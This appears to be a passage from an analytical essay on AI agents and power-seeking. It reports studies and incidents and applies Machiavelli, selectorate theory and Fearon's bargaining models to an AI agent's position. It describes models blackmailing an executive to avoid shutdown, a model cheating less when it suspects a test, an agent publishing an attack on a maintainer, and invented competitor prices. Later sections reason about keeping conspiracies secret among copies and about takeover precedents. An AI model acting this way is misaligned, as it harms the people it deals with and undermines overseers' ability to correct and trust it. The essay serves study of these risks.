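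Deception wasn't necessary for success either. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", but Astra's result suggests that better alignment doesn't have to mean worse performance.

### A threat of replacement

Power is part of the task in a business simulation, but *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined what models do when someone threatens their own position. The study gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with another system, and that the executive is having an affair.

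Models often threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers also varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's new direction and whether the company planned to replace the model. Either one alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models, but with neither, the models almost never misbehaved. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

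The version with neither a conflict nor a threat changes how useful leverage would be but leaves the rest of the situation much the same. The models' choices changed as a planner's would, which is real evidence that they represented their position and that this affected what they did.

The usual objection is that the scenario pointed to one way out. The inbox held few messages, one of them revealed the affair, and the designers had blocked the milder remedies. Anyone who has read a thriller would recognize the email about the affair as material for blackmail. In the control, the affair alone did not prompt blackmail, but this answers only part of the objection. An agent in a real company would have to notice one useful message among thousands, without a deadline to prompt a search, and would usually have other options, such as asking for a delay.

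The study also doesn't show whether the models predicted the result correctly, because it ended once the model had sent its threat. The executive might have given in, or he might equally have confessed to his wife, called the IT department and had the system switched off an hour early. Blackmail gives the victim a strong reason to get rid of the blackmailer, which is a poor outcome for an agent that can't escape or hide its servers. The high rates therefore measure how readily the models tried to use leverage, which isn't evidence that they judged it well.

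Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic later argued that the models were continuing what looked like a dramatic story, as the persona view would predict. The further training they tried made blackmail much rarer.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer models are harder to judge by such scenarios because they are better at recognising them as tests. Lynch and colleagues had already found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55 percent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5 percent of the time when it wrote that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the model might be more likely to call the situation a test in runs where it would not have blackmailed the executive anyway.

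A small experiment on a newer model comes closer to proving it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent after peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

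Anthropic's own checks support this. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the network's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reports very little about how that awareness changed the choices. Without that information, good behavior in staged dilemmas is weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

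A model that infers who is watching, and acts on that inference, represents something important about its own position, but it can still be quite wrong about what follows. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the result when Andon Labs ran Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. The model correctly identified the setting as a test and recalled details from the paper about it, such as that each product had a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question.

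Much of this was correct, since the benchmark does contain suppliers that cheat or fail. But Fable 5.2 missed out on wholesale prices because it bargained weakly and placed only small orders, and it finished 12th. Its knowledge of the test did not help it win, and its suspicion may have hurt it.

### The agent and the maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a request to add a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). In the post, as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and said he had decided "that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

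The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work, and manage its own reminders. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but it appears in a list of denials and seems to be missing a "not".

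The agent also had a file describing its character as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions included "Don't stand down" if the agent was right, but also not to be an asshole. None of them called for an attack on anyone. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. Evidence for the first possibility includes 59 hours of continuous activity and research and writing faster than any person could manage. But the operator is anonymous, and no outsider has seen the agent's private logs.

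If the agent acted alone, it correctly identified who controlled access to the library and made its status as an AI the central grievance of its post. It is much less certain that the agent planned to use Shambaugh's reputation as leverage. Programmers have posted many angry complaints online about having their work rejected, and an agent instructed to blog and stand its ground could produce another without expecting it to change anyone's mind.

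The attack failed to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code. He wrote about it in public, the story spread, and the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The agent published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account has since gone quiet. Open-source projects depend on the goodwill of volunteers who talk to one another, so attacking one of them was a very bad move for a newcomer that wanted to keep contributing. The attack still did harm, which shows that an agent can use power to hurt someone without having good judgment about it. Shambaugh thinks that others could now produce such attacks easily and with little risk of discovery.

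### Longer tasks and leverage

General competence rose very quickly while these agents were misjudging shopkeeping and volunteers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures competence by a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

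The 27-hour estimate is imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applies to the new tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate was much more robust, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

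Nobody has measured skill at gaining leverage in the same way, so it is unclear whether it has kept pace, and the nearest substitutes are poor. The record balance on Vending-Bench 2 has risen steadily, by about $822 a month, rather than doubling repeatedly, but the sales a single vending machine can make also limit the balance. The models' tactics have changed less than their balances. Opus 5.5 invented competitors' prices in September 2026, much as Opus 4.6 had at the start of the year.

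METR's tasks that call for judgment may be a better guide. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models tried tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Gaining leverage over someone depends on judgment at least as much as these tasks do.

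Agents' skill at gaining leverage has probably lagged. The agents succeeded against simulated suppliers, while real employees talked Claudius into losses and a real maintainer refused to give in. But that comparison is unfair to current models, because the real cases involved older ones. It also mixes skill with willingness. Developers now train models not to threaten or collude, and a model that declines to use leverage will look as if it can't.

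A better measure would exclude threats and lies. Researchers could have each new generation of models buy stock from real wholesalers using only honest tactics, such as ordering more, paying earlier or citing genuine competing quotes, and compare their discounts with those experienced human buyers get from the same firms. After a few generations, they could plot the results next to METR's curve.

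## How an AI system's position differs from that of a human power-seeker

A human buyer who uses negotiating tactics to win a discount from a wholesaler can also sign a contract, will remember next year who kept their word, and could lose a job by cheating. An AI agent may use the same tactics without being able to sign a contract, remember past deals, or lose a job. People in something like the buyer's position wrote most of what models read about power, so an agent has to work out which parts apply to it.

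Advice about how other people behave mostly applies to an AI agent too, because the agent still deals with human administrators, suppliers and managers. Machiavelli remarked in *The Prince* that men forget the death of a father sooner than the loss of their inheritance. If he was right about property owners, they will resent an agent's overspending as much as a clerk's. Advice that depends on what the power-seeker is like needs more checking.

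### Other people's money and machines

Machiavelli warned rulers against being generous with their own wealth but thought they could be very generous with other people's, as Caesar and Alexander were when they improved their reputations by giving away plunder. An AI agent that took this advice literally would spend freely, because it has no legal standing and owns nothing. But Caesar took his plunder from people he had defeated, whereas an AI purchasing agent spends the money of a research group that can replace the agent.

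Machiavelli's account of dependence fits an AI agent much better. He thought rulers who owe their position to someone else's favour or troops depend entirely on that person's goodwill and luck, which are both unstable. He considered borrowed troops dangerous even when they win, because "if they conquer you remain their prisoner". An AI agent is similarly dependent because it runs on computers that other people own and maintain.

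Machiavelli's remedy for depending on other people's soldiers, which is to raise your own, is less useful to an AI agent. Cesare Borgia, his model of a new prince, started with French soldiers, switched to mercenaries and finally relied on his own men. Borgia could do this because he could pay soldiers and command them in his own name. An AI agent can do neither, and people who saw it trying to become independent of them would have good reason to shut it down.

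Machiavelli also observed that prophets who can only persuade tend to fail, because people are easy to convince but hard to keep convinced. The trials of AI persuasion fit this, since most of the effect on political opinions faded within months. A prophet with an army could force people to keep believing, but an AI agent normally has to persuade them again.

### Whose support a ruler needs

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes political systems using two numbers. The *selectorate* (S) is the number of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* (W) is the smallest number of them whose support keeps the leader in office.

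Leaders who need the support of only a small coalition have more incentive to be corrupt. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to each person. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, each can get $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. With 100 supporters to satisfy, the leader can give each only $10, so they will prefer the public good.

The size of the selectorate affects loyalty. A challenger can promise to reward the leader's supporters, but may drop them after taking power. In the model, a defector's chance of a place in the new leader's lasting coalition is W/S. To see why this matters, set public goods aside and suppose that 10 supporters each expect the same payment every year for ten years. A challenger offers each of them $100 in the first year, and will afterwards pay the old leader's rate to whoever is in the new coalition. The old leader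 must then pay at least:

| Chance of a place in the new coalition | Yearly payment that keeps a supporter loyal |
|---|---|
| 10% (selectorate of 100) | $11 |
| 50% (selectorate of 20) | $18 |
| 100% | $100 |

A dictator with a small coalition and a large selectorate can thus buy loyalty cheaply, but an agent usually can't. Its coalition might be the administrator who controls its login and the manager who pays for it, and both will probably keep their jobs if the company switches to another model. They are like the supporters in the last row, who have no reason to refuse a better offer. The agent also has no money of its own to give them and can offer only good work. A consultant hired to maintain this particular agent might be more loyal.

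The theory is still useful for identifying whose support matters, but the evidence for it is disputed. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) argue that the statistical technique used to support it introduces omitted variable bias, a problem similar to the confounding in the chronicle of rulers.

A power-seeker's dependence on other people can also change. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, find that a leader's response to the threat of revolution depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. An AI system's dependence on people would likewise fall if machines did more of the work of running data centres and power stations.

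### Promises that nobody can enforce

War destroys lives and resources, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that they conceal or exaggerate their strength. Another is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would accept a deal but at least one would later have an incentive to break it.

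Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 unit a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's. Having all of it forever is therefore worth 10 units. One state is rising and would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war against the other this year, but an 80 percent chance from next year on. War would reduce the declining state's payoff by 1 unit.

- If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 units.
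- If it waits, the rising state can demand 90 percent from next year on, because fighting would then gain the declining state nothing more. Even if it gets everything this year, it can expect only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 units.

Both states would be better off if the rising state kept a promise to take only 30 percent forever. The declining state would get 7 units, and the rising state would get its expected winnings from a war without the cost of fighting. But once the rising state is stronger, nothing stops it from demanding more, so the declining state attacks. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies all three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon describes.

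In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this kind of model to AI with broadly human capabilities and argues that commitment problems would be especially likely between such systems and people. He also expects problems from concealed or misjudged strength, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

For an AI purchasing agent today, however, the commitment problem is largely absent. An administrator can raise the agent's spending limit without trusting its promise to use it well, because the administrator can lower the limit again. This dependence, which Machiavelli saw as a weakness, also makes people more willing to grant the agent power. Letting the agent block such changes would be more like giving Stalin the islands he demanded from Finland in 1939, which were tiny but which the Finns feared he would use to demand more.

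A developer can retrain an AI system after it has made a promise, so the system may be unable to guarantee what it will do next month. But developers may also be able to show that a model's promise is sincere, which no king could show about his own. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that tools for reading a network's internal workings could make commitments verifiable.

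### Reputation, separate audiences and heirs

Fearon notes that states sometimes fight wars they expect to lose in order to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. This makes sense if the state will still exist when the next enemy considers attacking. An AI agent may remember nothing after its current job, and its reputation mostly belongs to the model or the company that runs it. If one copy invents a competitor's quote when bargaining with a wholesaler and the wholesaler finds out, the wholesaler may distrust every other copy. An agent has a strong reason to be honest if it cares about all the copies, and a weaker one if it cares only about its current job.

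Machiavelli admired the Roman emperor Severus, who faced two rivals and didn't want to fight both at once. Severus offered to share power with Albinus, defeated the other rival, and then turned on Albinus. This worked because Albinus couldn't see what Severus was planning elsewhere. An AI agent could deal with many more people than an emperor could, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. But its operator can often keep all of those conversations in one log, which only helps if somebody reads it and compares what the agent told each person.

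Death and inheritance shaped much of the politics that Machiavelli described. Borgia owed his position to his father, Pope Alexander VI, and planned carefully for his father's death. He told Machiavelli that he had thought of everything except that he might be dying himself at the time. An AI agent can also lose its patron, for instance when the manager who chose it leaves, and a change of management may remove both the manager and the agent.

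Advice about heirs is less reliable for AI systems. After conspirators murdered Annibale Bentivogli, the people of Bologna killed them and brought in a man thought to be a blacksmith's son to govern, because he was said to be a Bentivogli. Users can also be loyal to a model's name, but the developer decides which system has that name, and a new version may have quite different aims. Machiavelli also warned in the *Discourses* that a prince is never secure while those he has deposed are alive. That may hold for people whom an AI system displaces, but a retired model's stored weights can't do anything unless someone runs them.

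| Difference | Lesson from human politics | Does it hold for an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| No legal standing or property | Be generous with other people's wealth | Misleads, because the owners can replace the system |
| Others control its hardware and staff | Borrowed troops leave a ruler at the lender's mercy | Transfers, but raising one's own troops is not a comparable remedy |
| Others control its hardware and staff | Supporters stay loyal because a new leader may exclude them | Usually misleads, because they keep their places when the system changes |
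| Others can copy, alter or switch it off | A rising power can't make its promises credible | Transfers with changes, because people can rely on reversibility instead |
| Broken memory and no lasting personal reputation | Accept losses now to deter later challengers | Transfers with changes, because copies share the reputation |
| Many simultaneous conversations | Reassure one rival while fighting another | Misleads if someone can compare the conversations |
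| No mortality, family or succession | Prepare for a patron's death | Transfers, with departure or a change of supplier in place of death |
| No mortality, family or succession | Count on loyalty to the family name | Misleads, because the developer chooses the successor and its aims |

### Would copies betray one another?

Machiavelli thought that most conspiracies fail because of the conspirators themselves. Anyone who learns of a plot can gain a sure reward by revealing it, while joining offers only an uncertain reward and a good chance of execution. He considered discovery almost unavoidable once a plot had more than three or four members. If each accomplice independently has a 10 percent chance of informing, the secret survives 73 percent of the time with three accomplices and 35 percent with ten.

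One answer is that copies of a model wouldn't have this problem. They have the same weights and perhaps the same aims, so a reward for informing might not tempt any of them. A copy has no personal wealth to increase and may not care whether it or another copy continues. Copies in the same situation might also make the same choice, so adding copies would not raise the risk of exposure. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being the kind that informs, and every copy acts the same way, the secret is kept 90 percent of the time whether there are ten copies or a thousand.

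Copies of a model can have different interests, because identical weights don't guarantee a shared goal. Two copies that each want *their own* job to finish first will compete for the same computing time. Operators also assign copies different goals. In games such as Among Us, copies of one model have readily deceived each other when the rules put them on opposite sides.

Copies also see different prompts, and their output is partly random. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 0.1 percent chance of reporting a plot, it would stay secret only 37 percent of the time. A copy also cannot be sure whether an invitation to join a plot comes from another copy or from an overseer running a test.

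Overseers also have an advantage that no prince had, because a model's developer can put fresh copies in the same situation as often as it likes and see whether they go along with the plot. A prince had to catch a conspirator before he could question him, and might catch someone like Theodorus of Syracuse, who protected his accomplices by accusing the king's friends. Greater similarity between copies gives them less to fear from one another's separate interests, but it also lets an overseer learn more from testing any one of them.

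The second answer seems more plausible for current agents in ordinary work, because their goals come largely from the prompt and different users want different things. The first would become more plausible if training gave every copy a strong aim that didn't depend on its assigned task. Either way, an agent that copied Machiavelli's rule about three or four accomplices would be relying on an estimate for people who want to save their own lives.

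### Cortés and other precedents

Some people see history as evidence that a small group with modest advantages can take control of a much larger society. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo criticises the usual simple model of military takeover, in which a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined or grow much faster than they do.

Kokotajlo's counterexamples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook chapter, puts Cortés's force at 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. Kokotajlo attributes such victories to somewhat better technology and greater experience of conquest and diplomacy, including the ability to win local allies. An AI system might similarly succeed by advising one human faction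 against another, without inventing extraordinary weapons.

The usual objection is that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight as Spanish military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso, though a critic pointed out that Afonso mostly took trading ports rather than whole civilisations. Kokotajlo later read several histories of the conquests and did not change his overall view.

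These cases are good evidence against the simple model, since a single small force conquering an empire is enough to refute it. They are much weaker evidence about how likely an AI system is to do the same. Cortés led armed men who could fight on without help from home, and the governor of Cuba, who had sent him, had no way to stop him remotely. The alliances are more informative. After the victory, Cortés asserted Spanish authority over the native groups that had helped him. These groups faced Fearon's commitment problem, because helping Cortés win removed the rival power that had made him need them.

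### Strategic logic without a human subject

Critics object that comparing AI systems to human power-seekers brings in assumptions about motives and social standing. Machiavelli explained conspiracies by hatred, injured honour, love of country and the desire to rule, but an AI system need not have any of these motives. His princes also had relatives, titles and followers who recognised their right to command. A reader who assumes an AI system is in the same position may expect it to want to rule, and may also overestimate how many people would obey it.

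A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the introduction to Goldstein's paper, wrote that working out how ants might negotiate with humans would be only a small part of the ants' survival problem. If the gap in capability between AI systems and people became that large, a theory of bargaining between rough equals might be of little use. That is a serious objection to using the theory for distant forecasts, but not to applying it to an agent that still needs an administrator's approval.

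The best reply to the critics is that leverage, dependence and commitment don't require human drives. The players in Fearon's model are states, which don't have a human psychology. He stresses that distrust can arise "from the situation" even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that leaders want office partly because they need it to achieve any other political goal, and the same reasoning could apply to an AI system whose only goal is to finish its work. However, the leaders in their model also value office for its own sake and keep any money they don't spend on supporters.

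Such models therefore apply to an AI system only if their inputs do, so anyone using them has to ask what the system wants, how much it values the future and what it would lose by being switched off. Human writing suggests answers that fit people. For instance, an AI system that assumed it valued next year as much as a young prince does might give up a lot for a reputation it would never use.

Writing about AI could supply better answers, but much of it is fiction, and much of the rest, including Goldstein's paper, is about systems that don't yet exist. Permission settings, reports of agents' mistakes and accounts of how developers retire old models describe real systems, though they go out of date quickly. A model may learn more about its own position from a page explaining who can revoke its login than from a story about a computer that escapes through the network.
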